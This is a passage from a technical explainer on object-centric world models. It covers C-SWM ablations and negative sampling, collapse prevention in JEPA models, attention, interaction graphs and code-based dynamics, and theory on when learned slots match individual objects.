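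The transition model appears only in H. The second term, which handles the "false transitions", only compares two encoded states, so it would be the same if the dynamics were completely wrong. It only requires the encoder to tell one scene from another, which is a weakness when the scenes are easy to tell apart.

### Measuring predictions by rank

A raw distance in latent space is hard to interpret because a model can halve all its errors by halving the scale of its latent states. Kipf and colleagues therefore score predictions by rank, and recommend using ranks alongside or instead of pixel errors.

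For a ten-step test, the model encodes the first image and produces a ten-step rollout. The researchers then encode the image that actually appeared ten steps later, along with a set of reference images from other moments in the test data. The prediction's rank is 1 if it is closer to the encoding of the actual image than every reference encoding is, 2 if one reference encoding is closer, and so on.

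Hits at 1 is the percentage of predictions with rank 1. Mean reciprocal rank gives partial credit by averaging 1/rank over all predictions. Three predictions with ranks 1, 2 and 4 would have a Hits at 1 of 33% and a mean reciprocal rank of (1 + ½ + ¼) / 3, or 58%.

### What each part contributes

Kipf and colleagues removed parts of C-SWM one at a time to see which mattered. They also trained an autoencoder. It first learned to compress and reconstruct whole images and then, with its encoder frozen, learned to predict the compressed states. The table gives Hits at 1 on 2D shapes.

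| | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full C-SWM | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Without the graph network | 99.9 | 97.4 | 89.7 |
| Without separate slots | 54.5 | 34.4 | 24.1 |
| Pixel reconstruction instead of the contrastive loss | 49.9 | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| Autoencoder | 98.7 | 36.1 | 6.5 |

The autoencoder's predictions are nearly perfect after one step but almost useless after ten, because a rollout feeds each error into the next prediction. A model can therefore score well on one-step prediction and still be no good for planning.

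Replacing the contrastive loss hurt performance the most. That version still had slots and a graph network, but its ten-step score was lower than the autoencoder's. It also did poorly on 3D blocks, scoring 3.1 compared with 99.9 for the full model. So slots alone didn't produce good predictions, and how the model learned to fill them mattered at least as much.

The score of 24.1 without separate slots is imperfect evidence for slots, because that version puts the whole scene into one vector and also removes the graph network. Its scores varied a lot across four training runs, with a standard error of 11.2 points. Later work also found that a contrastive model without slots can match C-SWM.

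Removing only the graph network seems surprisingly harmless. The one-step score is still 99.9, even though the model can't detect when one block is in another's way. With five blocks on 25 cells, about 13% of random moves run into another block, because a move stays on the grid 80% of the time and the target cell then contains one of the other four blocks with a probability of 4 in 24. The score stays high because a prediction that puts one block one cell away from its true position is usually closer to the true state than a randomly chosen arrangement is, and so still counts as a hit under Hits at 1. Testing blocked moves separately would show better than the overall score whether the model has learned blocking.

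C-SWM keeps H outside the maximum, a small change from TransE's loss that had an unexpectedly large effect. TransE applies the maximum to the whole expression, which gives max(0, γ + H − H̃). In the two-slot example, both losses are 0.700. If the model doubles every coordinate, squared distances quadruple, so H rises to 0.02 and H̃ to 1.22. The TransE loss is then max(0, 1 + 0.02 − 1.22) = 0, and training on this example stops, although the prediction is no better relative to the size of the grid. C-SWM's loss is still 0.02, because any remaining prediction error counts.

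With the TransE version of the loss, the ten-step score fell from 99.9 to 12.6. Larger margins of 5 and 10 raised it only to 15.8 and 18.7. Kipf and colleagues think this is probably because the model can satisfy this loss by making its latent states larger. The one-step score was still 95.9, so again the problem was much easier to see in long rollouts.

### The learned transition graphs

Each slot holds only two numbers, so a person can plot everything it contains. To make the transition graphs, Kipf and colleagues encoded many test images, drew each latent state of one slot as a point, and connected the points according to the transitions the model predicted. For the blocks, the result is the grid described earlier, possibly rotated or mirrored, in which moves into occupied cells have no effect.

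The loss depends only on distances between latent states, and rotating or mirroring all of them leaves those distances unchanged, so training doesn't favour an upright grid. If the transformation from block positions to latent states is exactly linear apart from a shift, three images are enough to work it out, as long as their block positions are known and don't lie on a line. The regular spacing probably comes from the transition model, which adds a change to each slot. The model has less to learn if "right" always adds the same vector than if every cell needs its own rule.

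The graphs were almost identical for all five blocks, so a person who can read the red slot can read the blue one in the same way. The same graphs for the version trained on pixels lacked the regular structure. This is some of the best evidence that the contrastive loss made the slots more readable as well as more accurate, though it comes from a world whose entire state is five positions on a grid.

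The graphs also showed where the model failed. In a simulation of three bodies attracting one another by gravity, the slots tracked each body's position and velocity, and the plotted paths were smooth. But one body followed a path very different from those in the training data, and the predicted transitions visibly differed from the true ones.

### Where C-SWM does worse

The advantage of slots was much smaller outside the block worlds. In the three-body simulation, C-SWM scored 75.5 after ten steps, compared with 67.9 for the autoencoder, but the autoencoder was slightly ahead after five steps. In Pong, the best C-SWM had one slot, which makes it a scene-centric model. It scored 11.5 after ten steps, while three slots scored 9.5 and five scored 5.3. In Space Invaders, five slots did best but scored only 11.8. Kipf and colleagues suggest choosing the number of slots by testing on held-out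 data, which is sensible for prediction but may select a model that a person can't read object by object.

Space Invaders also has many aliens that look the same. A filter that responds to one of them responds to all of them, so C-SWM's extractor can't give each alien its own slot. Slot Attention handles such cases better because its slots start out different and compete for parts of the image.

The latent states were also harder to read in the Atari games. Kipf and colleagues attribute this to similar objects having different roles and to the actions, which affect one object directly and many others indirectly. C-SWM gives the joystick action to every slot in these games, so it lacks the hint it gets in the block worlds about which object belongs in which slot.

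Training runs reliably found the same kind of representation in the block worlds, but in Atari and the three-body simulation the result depended on the random starting weights. Some of those runs found representations that were worse for prediction. A person who had learned to interpret one trained model might have to start again with one from another run.

C-SWM also assumes that the same state and action always lead to the same result. When one of the five blocks moved at random at every step, the ten-step score fell from 99.9 to 90.4. The model can predict only one position for that block, so its best prediction will tend to lie between several cells, where no block can be. It also has no memory, so it can use only what is visible in the current observation.

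The architecture makes it easy for the model to separate objects but doesn't require it. Kipf and colleagues point out that in the three-body simulation, the model could store the same description in every slot and ignore the interactions. The transition graphs are evidence that it didn't, but a new environment would need the same check.

### Choosing the negative samples

C-SWM draws its negative samples at random from the whole training set. In the block worlds, this set consists of 100-step episodes, each starting from a new random arrangement, so a negative sample nearly always comes from a different episode. In *The Impact of Negative Sampling on Contrastive Structured World Models*, Biza, van der Pol and Kipf (2021) showed that this sampling method can severely degrade the model's performance, even in the world where it was almost perfect.

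Biza and colleagues made the red and blue blocks immovable and changed nothing else. The average ten-step Hits at 1 on 2D shapes was now 14.0. The model had learned to detect the red and blue blocks but had not learned the transitions at all. Biza and colleagues think the model can achieve a low loss using only the two fixed blocks. These can be placed in 25 × 24 = 600 ways, so two episodes share a placement only about once in 600 cases. The encoder can therefore distinguish almost any state from its negative sample by the positions of these two blocks. Since the blocks never move, the transition model can also predict their slots perfectly by predicting no change.

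This is a partial form of collapse. The latent state still differs between episodes, but it stays the same within each one, whatever the other three blocks do. Someone who checked only the red and blue slots would find them accurate and might conclude the model was working.

Biza and colleagues fixed the problem by taking half of the negative samples from the same episode. Red and blue are in the same place in both states, so the encoder has to use the other blocks to tell the states apart. The score on 2D shapes rose from 14.0 to 95.8, and on 3D blocks from 9.9 to 68.2. If all the negative samples came from the same episode, the model could instead ignore anything that stays fixed during an episode.

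The Atari experiments used a different method, drawing negative samples from other episodes at the same time step. Every Atari episode starts at the beginning of the game and lasts ten random actions, so states from the same time step are similar and make harder negative samples. In Space Invaders, for example, the spaceship can't move far in two actions. This method raised the ten-step score from 8.9 to 28.2 in Pong with one slot, and from 17.0 to 37.6 in Space Invaders with three. One slot was still the best choice in Pong. The gains were smaller with better training settings from a later paper. With three slots in Pong, for example, the score rose only from 19.0 to 22.7.

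The choice of comparison states also affects the evaluation. Biza and colleagues collected more varied Atari data by letting a trained agent play for a random number of steps before each episode. They expected this to be harder, but the ordinary C-SWM's ten-step score in Space Invaders rose to 96.4. The reference states came from very different points in the game, so the right one was easy to recognise. When the model had to pick the correct state from others in the same episode, it scored 17.5. Random guessing would score roughly 10, because each episode has only about ten states.

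Using negative samples from the same episode half of the time raised the within-episode score to 37.7 but lowered the ordinary score from 96.4 to 46.5. In Pong, the same change lowered both scores after ten steps. No single way of choosing negative samples was best, and Biza and colleagues found that using more of them didn't help either. In Pong, 4,096 per transition did about as well as one.

A slot model may leave out anything that its training comparisons don't require. This matters for interpretability because a person who can read a slot for red can't infer from it whether the model has also kept track of green.

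### Avoiding collapse without negative samples

Many newer world models predict latent states without negative samples. Most are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, describe two main ways to stop JEPAs from collapsing. One is to add a regulariser, an extra loss term that keeps the latent states spread out. The other is to use an encoder already trained on something else.

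LeWorldModel, or LeWM, is a simple example of the first approach. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train its encoder and transition model together from pixels, with each frame encoded as a single vector of 192 numbers. The loss is

L = ‖*ẑ* − *z*′‖² + λ SIGReg(Z),

where *ẑ* is the predicted next latent state, *z*′ is the true one, Z is a batch of latent states and λ is a constant, usually 0.1. SIGReg measures how far the batch is from a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. Testing this directly in 192 dimensions is difficult, so it proceeds in three steps.

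1. It picks a random direction and projects every latent state in the batch onto it, which leaves one number per state.
2. It compares those numbers with a standard bell curve, using a statistical test by Epps and Pulley.
3. It repeats this for 1,024 directions and averages the results.

A mathematical theorem guarantees that a distribution that matches the bell curve in every direction is the desired Gaussian.

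The test averages exp(*ith*) over the projected numbers *h* for various values of *t*, where *i* is the square root of −1, and compares each average with exp(−*t*²/2), the value for a bell curve. If every latent state has collapsed to zero, the average is always 1. The bell curve's value is 0.61 at *t* = 1 and 0.14 at *t* = 2, so the squared differences are 0.15 and 0.75. The collapsed model has no prediction error, but this penalty applies in every direction.

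Min, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* that without the regulariser, LeWM's prediction error falls to about two millionths, but its success at reaching goals by planning also falls on all four tasks.

| | With regulariser | Without |
|---|---|---|
| PushT (pushing a T-shaped block) | 92% | 2% |
| TwoRoom (moving between two rooms) | 88% | 40% |
| Reacher (positioning a two-joint arm) | 55.6% | 18% |
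| Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm) | 74% | 48% |

Most of these figures come from a single set of 50 attempts, and Min and colleagues present them as an illustration rather than a controlled comparison. Still, they show why a low prediction error in latent space is meaningless unless the latent states differ from one another. The collapsed model scored 48% on Cube, which suggests that an agent can often succeed at that task without a useful world model.

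LeWM's main practical advantage is that λ is the only setting in its loss that needs much tuning. The loss in PLDM, an earlier model of the same kind, has seven terms and six weights. On PushT, LeWM succeeded more than 80% of the time for any λ from 0.01 to 0.2, though it did much worse at 0.5. Maes and colleagues also added a pixel reconstruction loss, which lowered success on PushT from 96% to 86%. They suggest that the added loss made the model store visual details that don't matter for control. This agrees with the argument against pixel losses, though the results varied by several points between training runs.

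A fixed target shape has its own drawback. LeWM did worse than its rivals on TwoRoom, the simplest task, where mainly the position of one dot changes. Maes and colleagues think that two coordinates may not provide enough variety to fill a 192-dimensional Gaussian. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) objects more generally that SIGReg imposes the same shape whatever the environment.

The alternative in that paper comes from the transitions themselves and builds on *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), in which the model also has to infer the action from the latent states before and after it. If those states were always identical, the model couldn't tell "left" from "right", so this task discourages collapse. But the encoder only has to keep whatever reveals the action, so it might still leave out an object that moves on its own.

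SIGReg doesn't guarantee that the latent states keep the right information either. According to *AVL-JEPA* (2026), most methods for preventing collapse constrain overall statistics of the latent states, such as their variance, and a model can meet these constraints while losing information about the dynamics. The immovable blocks caused a similar problem for C-SWM, whose latent states were well spread out but encoded only two of the five blocks.

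Even if all the information survives, it may be hard to read. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) points out that preventing collapse doesn't determine how a model arranges information across its coordinates. This follows from LeWM's loss, because rotation changes neither a Gaussian with equal spread in all directions nor squared distances. The loss would be the same whether Red's column were one of the 192 numbers or spread over all of them. C-SWM's loss also allows rotations, but in the block worlds they mixed only the two coordinates of the same block, so a person could still read each slot.

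The second approach avoids collapse by using a pretrained encoder and keeping it frozen. DINO-WM, for example, takes its latent states from DINOv2, the newer version of DINO, and trains only the transition model. Because the encoder doesn't change, training can't make prediction easier by giving every image the same latent state. However, the world model can use only the information that the pretrained features already contain.

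Object-centric models can do the same with pretrained slots. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) predicts slots without reconstructing pixels, and during training it hides some slots so that the model has to predict them from the others. Nazirjonov and colleagues build on this model but leave out the hiding step by default. This approach learns the slots first and then the dynamics, while C-SWM learns both together.

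Regularisers and pretrained features can also work together. *Underwater C3-JEPA* (2026), a slot-based model for underwater salvage robots, uses both SIGReg and frozen DINOv3 features. SIGReg shapes the latent states, but the model relies on rough masks of the target and gripper, and on reconstructing the pretrained features, to determine which slot represents which object.

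## Predicting how objects affect one another

Most objects don't affect one another most of the time. Over 100 random moves in the block world, C-SWM's graph network computes 2,000 edge vectors, of which only about 13 describe a block that is in the way. The others have some use, because the model has to check that the way is clear. But checking every pair takes more and more computation as objects are added, and nothing in the network marks the few edges that a person would want to look at.

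Later models represent interactions with attention weights, an explicit graph or code. A single collision is enough to compare them. Two identical blocks, one red and one blue, are each one unit wide and lie on a frictionless line. The red block slides right at one unit per frame, hits the stationary blue block and stops, and the blue block moves off at the same speed.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
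|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red's position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Blue's position | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

### Attention over slots

*SlotFormer* (Wu, Dvornik and colleagues, 2022) predicts slots with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It makes a prediction in five steps.

1. SAVi, which the researchers train beforehand on the same kind of video, turns each of the last six frames into slots.
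2. A linear map converts each slot to the length the transformer uses, and the model adds a code for the time of the frame. All slots in a frame get the same code, so their order doesn't matter.
3. The transformer's attention layers compare every slot in every frame with every other. Each slot then takes in a weighted mean of information from all of them, with weights that add up to 1.
4. A linear layer turns the results for the latest frame into a prediction for the next one. A shortcut connection carries each current slot forward, so slot 3 in one frame leads to slot 3 in the next.
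5. The model adds the predicted frame to its input, drops the oldest frame and repeats the process.

With seven slots and six frames, each attention layer compares 42 vectors with one another, or 42² = 1,764 pairs. This lets the model use past frames as well as the current one, which helps because a single frame shows where the red object is but not how fast it is moving. Wu and colleagues tested a version that applied the same transformer to one frame at a time and left the memory to a separate network for each slot. On CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding shapes, this version predicted images less accurately, with a perceptual error of 0.13 compared with 0.11 for SlotFormer.

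To limit the build-up of errors in a rollout, SlotFormer trains on its own predicted slots. Training it on the true slots instead raised the error on a similar set of videos from 0.080 to 0.106.

Rollouts from SlotFormer helped a separate network answer questions about what would happen next in CLEVRER videos, raising its accuracy from 87.3% to 93.3%. The gain was smaller on Physion, where the physics is more realistic and the task is to predict whether two objects will touch. Accuracy there rose from 65.2% to 67.1%, compared with 74.7% for people. SlotFormer takes no actions as input, so it can't predict the effects of actions taken during a rollout. In its one planning test, a set of physics puzzles called PHYRE, the only action was to place a ball before the rollout began.

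Wu and colleagues plotted the attention weights to see which slots each prediction drew on. In one video, a purple cube had just hit a purple sphere and was about to hit a yellow one. The prediction for the cube put high weight on the earlier collision and on the yellow sphere. The prediction for a red cylinder, which took no part in the collisions, put its weight on the cylinder itself. These plots match what a person would expect, but they are selected examples and show only the last attention layer. The researchers also found the plots less clear on CLEVRER, where objects are smaller.

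### Hiding objects during training

Attention lets a model use interactions but doesn't force it to. In the collision above, a model that continues each block's motion is wrong only around the moment of contact, so it can reach a low average error without learning anything about collisions.

C-JEPA, the model in *Causal-JEPA*, makes this shortcut harder to use. It starts with slots from a frozen encoder, usually VideoSAUR. During training, it hides the whole history of some randomly chosen slots except for the first frame, which identifies the missing object. A transformer then fills in the hidden history and predicts the future of every slot. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted and true slots, summed over everything the model had to fill in. At test time, the model gets the full history and predicts only the future.

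Suppose C-JEPA hides blue after frame 1. The model still has red's path, which stops at position 3 for no visible reason. Blue was at 4, so red must have hit it, and blue must now be moving right. A model that ignores red can't infer this. The paper proves more generally that a model can't reach the lowest possible error if it ignores the variables that carry information about a hidden object. The proof applies to filling in hidden histories, though. When the full history is available at test time, an object's own past may again be enough for most predictions.

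The main test used CLEVRER's counterfactual questions about what would have happened if an object had been absent. C-JEPA extended each video with a rollout, and a question-answering network was trained on the resulting slots. Without masking, the network answered 47.7% of these questions correctly. The paper also compared hiding whole objects with hiding the same share of slots individually or in connected stretches.

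| Share hidden | Whole objects | Single slots | Connected stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 7 | 49.7% | 56.9% | 57.8% |
| 2 in 7 | 50.3% | 65.8% | 61.7% |
| 3 in 7 | 63.6% | 51.1% | 67.2% |
| 4 in 7 | 68.8% | 68.9% | 69.8% |

Hiding four whole objects raised accuracy by 21 points, but hiding single slots worked just as well. This doesn't fit the paper's explanation well, because a model can often fill in a single missing slot from the same object's position one frame earlier and one frame later. Whole-object masking did better on questions about what happens next, with 86.9% compared with 82.2% and 82.9% when four in seven were hidden. With SAVi's slots, hiding two objects raised counterfactual accuracy from 41.1% to 60.2%, but hiding four lowered it to 34.1%.

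Counterfactual accuracy is also an indirect measure of the world model, because the test never removes the object and reruns C-JEPA. The question-answering network learns to infer the answer from slots that describe what really happened. Wu and colleagues had already reported 73.8% on counterfactual questions without using rollouts for them. Their question-answering network was of the same kind and read slots from the observed video. The two setups differ too much for a strict comparison, but the result shows that a good score on these questions doesn't require a world model.

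In planning tests on PushT, DINO-WM, which predicts features for 196 image patches, succeeded in 91.3% of attempts. Replacing the patches with slots lowered this to 60.7%. Using a predictor that fills in the slots jointly raised it to 76.0%, and also hiding one object during training, as C-JEPA does, raised it to 88.7%. C-JEPA's input for each frame was about 1% as large as DINO-WM's, and planning 50 attempts took 673 seconds instead of 5,763. The computation for attention grows quadratically with the number of inputs, so it matters much less when there are only a few slots. Masking may not be what makes slots work, since Nazirjonov and colleagues later found it unnecessary when the slots matched the objects well.

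### Is masking causal?

In everyday use, a causal model predicts what would happen if someone changed something. *Causal-JEPA* uses "causal" in a weaker sense, for predictions that run from past to future and remain stable when some objects are hidden. The paper explicitly says that it does not claim to have identified true causes.

In the collision, if C-JEPA hides red after frame 1, the model can infer that red was at position 1 in frame 2 and position 2 in frame 3, because blue starts moving in frame 5 and something must have hit it. This inference is sound, but it runs from effect to cause, since blue's later motion did not influence where red was.

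A hidden common cause creates a worse problem. Suppose the red and blue blocks ride on the same conveyor belt, which the camera can't see. Whenever C-JEPA hides the red block, the model can work out its position exactly from the blue block's, so training rewards the model for relying on the blue block. If an agent then pushes the blue block off the belt, the model may predict that the red block moves too. More masking wouldn't correct this, because the data contain no case in which one block moves without the other.

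In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) change events in the simulation rather than the model's input. They save a simulator's complete state and run it twice from there, once with an action and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. Everything else is the same, including the random numbers, so any difference between the two futures comes from the action. On the conveyor belt, pushing the blue object would change its path but not the red object's. They train the model on these differences as well as on ordinary predictions.

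In a synthetic test, Resani and Shi added this training to their own version of C-JEPA. The error in its predicted action effects fell from 0.0015 to 0.00035 in the one training run they report. They designed the test to expose the problem by strongly correlating some irrelevant variables with the action during training, then reversing the correlation. Still, the result shows that masking alone can leave a lot of room for improvement in predicting an action's effects.

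The same paired runs can show which object affects which. If blue starts to respond one step after red, the pair gives evidence for a link from red to blue. The test had four objects in a ring, each affecting the next. With links labelled in this way, the model recovered exactly the four true links in all three training runs. Without the labels, its links were open almost everywhere. But this model received the true variables instead of images, and the method needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same state, which a robot in a kitchen can't do.

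I would therefore call C-JEPA's training interaction-aware, not causal. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) also distinguishes dividing a state into objects from knowing how interventions change it.

### An explicit interaction graph

A model can also decide at each step which objects interact and leave out all other links. Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, do this with FIOC-WM, short for Factored Interactive Object-Centric World Model. It begins with slots built on pretrained image features and divides each slot into a constant part *c*, for properties such as colour or mass, and a dynamic part *d*, for properties such as position and velocity. Leaving out the noise terms, the next dynamic state of object *i* is

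*d*ᵢ′ = f_self(*d*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ, *a*) + Σⱼ f_inter(*d*ᵢ, *d*ⱼ, *c*ⱼ),

where *a* is the action and the sum covers only the objects *j* that currently interact with *i*.

In frame 4 of the collision, red has position 3 and velocity 1. On its own it would move to position 4 and keep its velocity, so f_self gives (4, 1). The interaction with blue adds (−1, −1), so red's next state is (3, 0), at rest in the same position. For blue, f_self gives (4, 0) and the interaction adds (1, 1), so its next state is (5, 1). In every other frame the sum of interactions is empty, and f_self alone determines each block's next state.

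The interaction graph is a table of zeros and ones, with an entry for each pair of objects, that records which terms are in the sum. The model infers a new graph at every step. A small recurrent network turns the states of each pair into a vector, from which the model estimates whether the two interact. Feng and colleagues tried two ways of learning the graph. In one, the model samples each link as on or off during training and learns which choices lead to good predictions. The other tests statistically whether one object's state helps predict the other object, given the remaining information. The graph makes interactions easier to read, but both methods still examine every pair, so the computation grows with the square of the number of objects.

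The agent also uses the graph to choose its actions. A high-level policy picks the next interaction, and a low-level policy finds the movements that produce it. To move a kettle to the stove, for example, the agent first aims for contact between the arm and the kettle, then between the kettle and the stove. Five objects allow 2²⁰ different graphs (about a million), so the high-level policy is limited to one or two objects at a time and changes one link per step.

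Feng and colleagues checked the inferred graphs in Sprites-World, a simulation of simple moving shapes in which the true interactions are known, by counting the links that differed from the true graph. FIOC-WM made fewer errors than methods that infer a graph from attention weights, and its accuracy fell less on new combinations of objects. This is evidence that an explicit graph is more reliable than attention weights, at least in a simple world.

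On Libero, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, the full system succeeded 81% of the time. Linking every pair of objects at every step lowered this to 63%. The high-level policy also chooses its goals from the graphs of these links, so the drop doesn't establish that sparse graphs improve prediction. If every pair is always linked, the goal "make the arm touch the kettle" no longer distinguishes one state from another, and that alone might explain the drop. Removing the high-level policy lowered success even more, to 58%.

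FIOC-WM did best when a task required a new combination of skills. In a simulated kitchen it succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 65% for EIT, an object-centric agent without a world model, and 59% for DreamerV3, a scene-centric one. The paper claims that FIOC-WM beat the other methods on all generalisation tasks, but in its own results FIOC-WM scored 91% when only the objects' attributes changed in a pushing and switching task, while EIT scored 92% and TD-MPC2, another scene-centric agent, scored 95%.

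### Dynamics written as code

The graph shows that blue affected red, but f_inter is still a neural network, and a person can't read from it what a collision does. Code can state the rule itself. A program for the two blocks might contain these lines, with red on the left:

```python
if touching(red, blue) and red.velocity > blue.velocity:
    red.velocity, blue.velocity = blue.velocity, red.velocity
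```

A person can read the code to see when the rule applies and what it does. They can check whether the rule looks for the blue block, whereas in the block world they needed an intervention to tell whether the model's prediction for the red block depended on the blue one.

In WorldCoder (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), a large language model writes such a program. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the program is Python code for the state, the transitions and the rewards. *Code World Model* (2026) adds that the agent refines the program by interacting with the environment. Once the program is finished, predictions need no further calls to the language model. The program always gives the same result for the same input, so a person can replay a prediction exactly and check it separately from the language model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) emphasises this advantage.

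According to *PoE-World* (2025), WorldCoder and similar systems learn from little data but struggle beyond simple grid worlds, because they have to search for a single large program that explains the whole environment. PoE-World instead combines many small programs in a product of experts. Each program gives a probability for every possible outcome, and the model multiplies the probabilities for each outcome and rescales the products to add up to 1.

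Suppose that under one rule, moving blocks keep moving, so red has a 90% chance of reaching position 4 and a 10% chance of staying at 3. Under another, blocks can't enter occupied space, and the chances of the same two outcomes are 1% and 99%. Multiplying the probabilities for each outcome gives 0.009 and 0.099, which rescale to about 8% and 92%. The combined model predicts that red stays, and a person can see that the second rule is responsible. A product of experts can also weight each rule by raising its probabilities to a power. A weight of zero turns a rule off, so a system can propose many rules and keep the ones that help.

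PoE-World learned models of complex Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, from a brief demonstration, and the paper reports that they were accurate enough to support planning. Multiplying the predictions of separate rules lets the model represent chance, which a single deterministic program can't do. However, explaining one prediction may require reading every rule that applied to it.

Both systems are readable largely because they work with symbols. The rule above refers to `red.velocity`, so something has to find the red block and measure its velocity before the rule can run. Slot models have to learn that step from images, and they often fail at it. A readable program that starts with the objects already identified therefore solves the easier part of the problem.

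### What each form shows about the collision

Suppose a third block, green, is far away, and each model predicts red's state after frame 4. The attention weights are invented for illustration.

| | What a person sees | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.6 on red, 0.3 on blue, 0.1 on green | Whether blue changed the prediction, and in which direction |
| Interaction graph | A link from blue to red, none from green | What blue does to red |
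| Rule in code | Touching blocks exchange velocities | Whether the variable `blue` really describes the blue block |

Attention weights are the hardest to interpret. Each one multiplies a vector of information, so a weight of 0.3 on blue has no effect if that vector is zero. The weights must add up to 1, so green may get some weight even if it is irrelevant. The prediction can also depend on blue when the last layer's weight on blue is zero, because red's vector may already contain information about blue from an earlier layer. *Causal-JEPA* treats its own attention plots for PHYRE as a rough guide to which slots matter and warns against reading them as causal graphs.

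A missing link in FIOC-WM's equation is more informative, because it removes green's term from the prediction altogether. But the link's absence applies only to the current state. If a person moved green next to red, the model might add the link, which would change the prediction.

Code gives the most complete account of how objects affect one another, provided its variables are right. If a blue object occupies two slots and the program reads its position from only one, the program may check for contact in the wrong place. Someone reading the code would then see a correct law of collisions but get a wrong prediction.

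## Finding out what a slot represents

A rule such as "touching blocks exchange velocities" is useful only to someone who knows which slot describes the blue block and which of that slot's numbers give the block's position. Training doesn't label the slots or their numbers. Under strict conditions, mathematical theory guarantees that each slot describes exactly one object, but it doesn't establish what the slot's numbers mean. Researchers have to find that out by experimenting on the trained model, and some of these experiments prove much less than they seem to.

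### Why images alone don't determine the code

A representation is disentangled if each part of it corresponds to one of the factors that produced the data, such as the position of one block. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

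Suppose the red and blue blocks are on a line at positions *r* and *b*, which vary independently and follow the same bell curve around zero. Let *u* = (*r* + *b*)/√2 and *v* = (*r* − *b*)/√2. Then *u* and *v* are also independent and follow the same bell curve as *r* and *b*. They also contain the same information, since they determine *r* and *b*. But if the red block moves by 1 and the blue one stays still, both *u* and *v* change by about 0.71.

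A collection of images therefore fits two descriptions equally well, one with *r* and *b* as the basic factors and one with *u* and *v*. A model that stores *r* and *b* separately is disentangled under the first description and completely entangled under the second. The images are the same either way, so a method that learns only from images can't determine which description is right. The theorem shows that any set of independent, continuously varying factors has infinitely many such recodings. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even infinite data doesn't help.

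The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real images have structure. Changing *u* alters two separate parts of the picture, while changing *r* alters only one. A model biased toward codes whose parts each affect one region would therefore learn *r* and *b*. Locatello and colleagues accept that such structure may make the task possible in practice if the model's built-in assumptions match the data. Slots are one such assumption.

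The same researchers trained more than 12,000 models without slots, using six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. Someone who trains a model to be readable will probably need some labelled examples to check whether it is.

### When each slot must match one object

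*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) assumes that an unknown process produces an image from a list of true slots, each containing the properties of one object. Its theorem has two conditions on this process and two on the model.

- Each pixel depends on at most one object. An object's pixels can change as it moves.
- The pixels of one object share information, so they don't split into two groups that vary independently.
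- The model loses no information about the scene, and its slots contain exactly as many numbers as the true slots.
- In the model's own decoder, each pixel depends on at most one slot.

The second condition defines what counts as one object. Suppose a slot contains a block's horizontal position and its shade. Small changes to these two numbers can change the left half of the block in two independent ways, and likewise the right half. The whole block can also change in only two independent ways, not four, because both halves depend on the same numbers. If the slot instead contained four numbers, two for each of two blocks, each block could change in two ways and the pair in four. The theory would count the pair as two objects because it splits into independent parts.

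If all four conditions hold, each learned slot matches exactly one true slot, up to an invertible function:

*ẑ*ⱼ = *h*ₖ(*z*ₖ),

where *z*ₖ is the true slot, *ẑ*ⱼ is the learned one and *h*ₖ is a smooth function that can be undone.

To see why, imagine that the model put the left half of the red block in one slot and the right half in another. Both halves depend on the red block's position, so either both slots store the position or some pixels have to draw on both slots. Storing the position twice would push out other information, because the model has only enough numbers to store everything once, and this would violate the third condition. Making pixels draw on both slots would violate the fourth.

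The theorem allows objects to be statistically dependent. For example, a scene with a cup is more likely to contain a table, but the cup and the table can still have separate slots.

Brady and colleagues also turned the fourth condition into a measurement. For each pixel and each pair of slots, they multiply how strongly the pixel depends on one slot by how strongly it depends on the other, then add up the results. A pixel whose dependences on two slots are 2 and 0.5 contributes 1, while a pixel that depends on a single slot contributes 0. Across 180 models trained on artificial data, those with a low total and a low reconstruction error recovered the true slots, as the theorem predicts. Slot Attention and two other methods showed the same tendency on images of two to four simple shapes, although these methods don't meet all the conditions.

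### Which conditions real scenes break

A pixel depends on two objects when it shows a reflection, a translucent object, or the border where one object partly hides another. These are common in kitchens and streets, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply there.

Most models also break the condition on the number of dimensions. In the image experiments, each slot had 16 numbers for an object with only five properties. To see what the extra numbers contained, the researchers tried to predict each object from the other objects' slots, and partly succeeded with every model. The decoder presumably ignores this extra information, since the models still separated the objects in the image.

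This matters for world models because a transition model usually takes the whole slot as input. It could use information about the blue block stored in the red block's slot, even if the decoder ignores that information. If someone then edits the blue slot to move the blue block, the prediction for the red block might still depend partly on the blue block's old position.

In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) relax the condition that each pixel depends on only one object. They assume that parts of the same object interact in more complicated ways than parts of different objects. Their theorem covers three levels of interaction between objects.

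| Level | What two objects may do to one pixel |
|---|---|
| 0 | Only one of them may affect it |
| 1 | Both may affect it, and their effects add up |
| 2 | The effect of one may also depend on the other, through products of two of their properties |

Level 0 gives the 2023 result. At level 2, a gold cube can reflect a purple cylinder if, for example, the brightness of the reflection is the cube's shininess times the cylinder's brightness. The parts of a single object must interact in more complicated ways than the chosen level allows between objects, or the object would again count as two under the theory. The theorem still requires some technical conditions and a model that loses no information, and it still identifies slots only up to an invertible function. An opaque object that hides another probably doesn't fit even level 2, because its effect on a pixel is closer to a switch than to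 a product.

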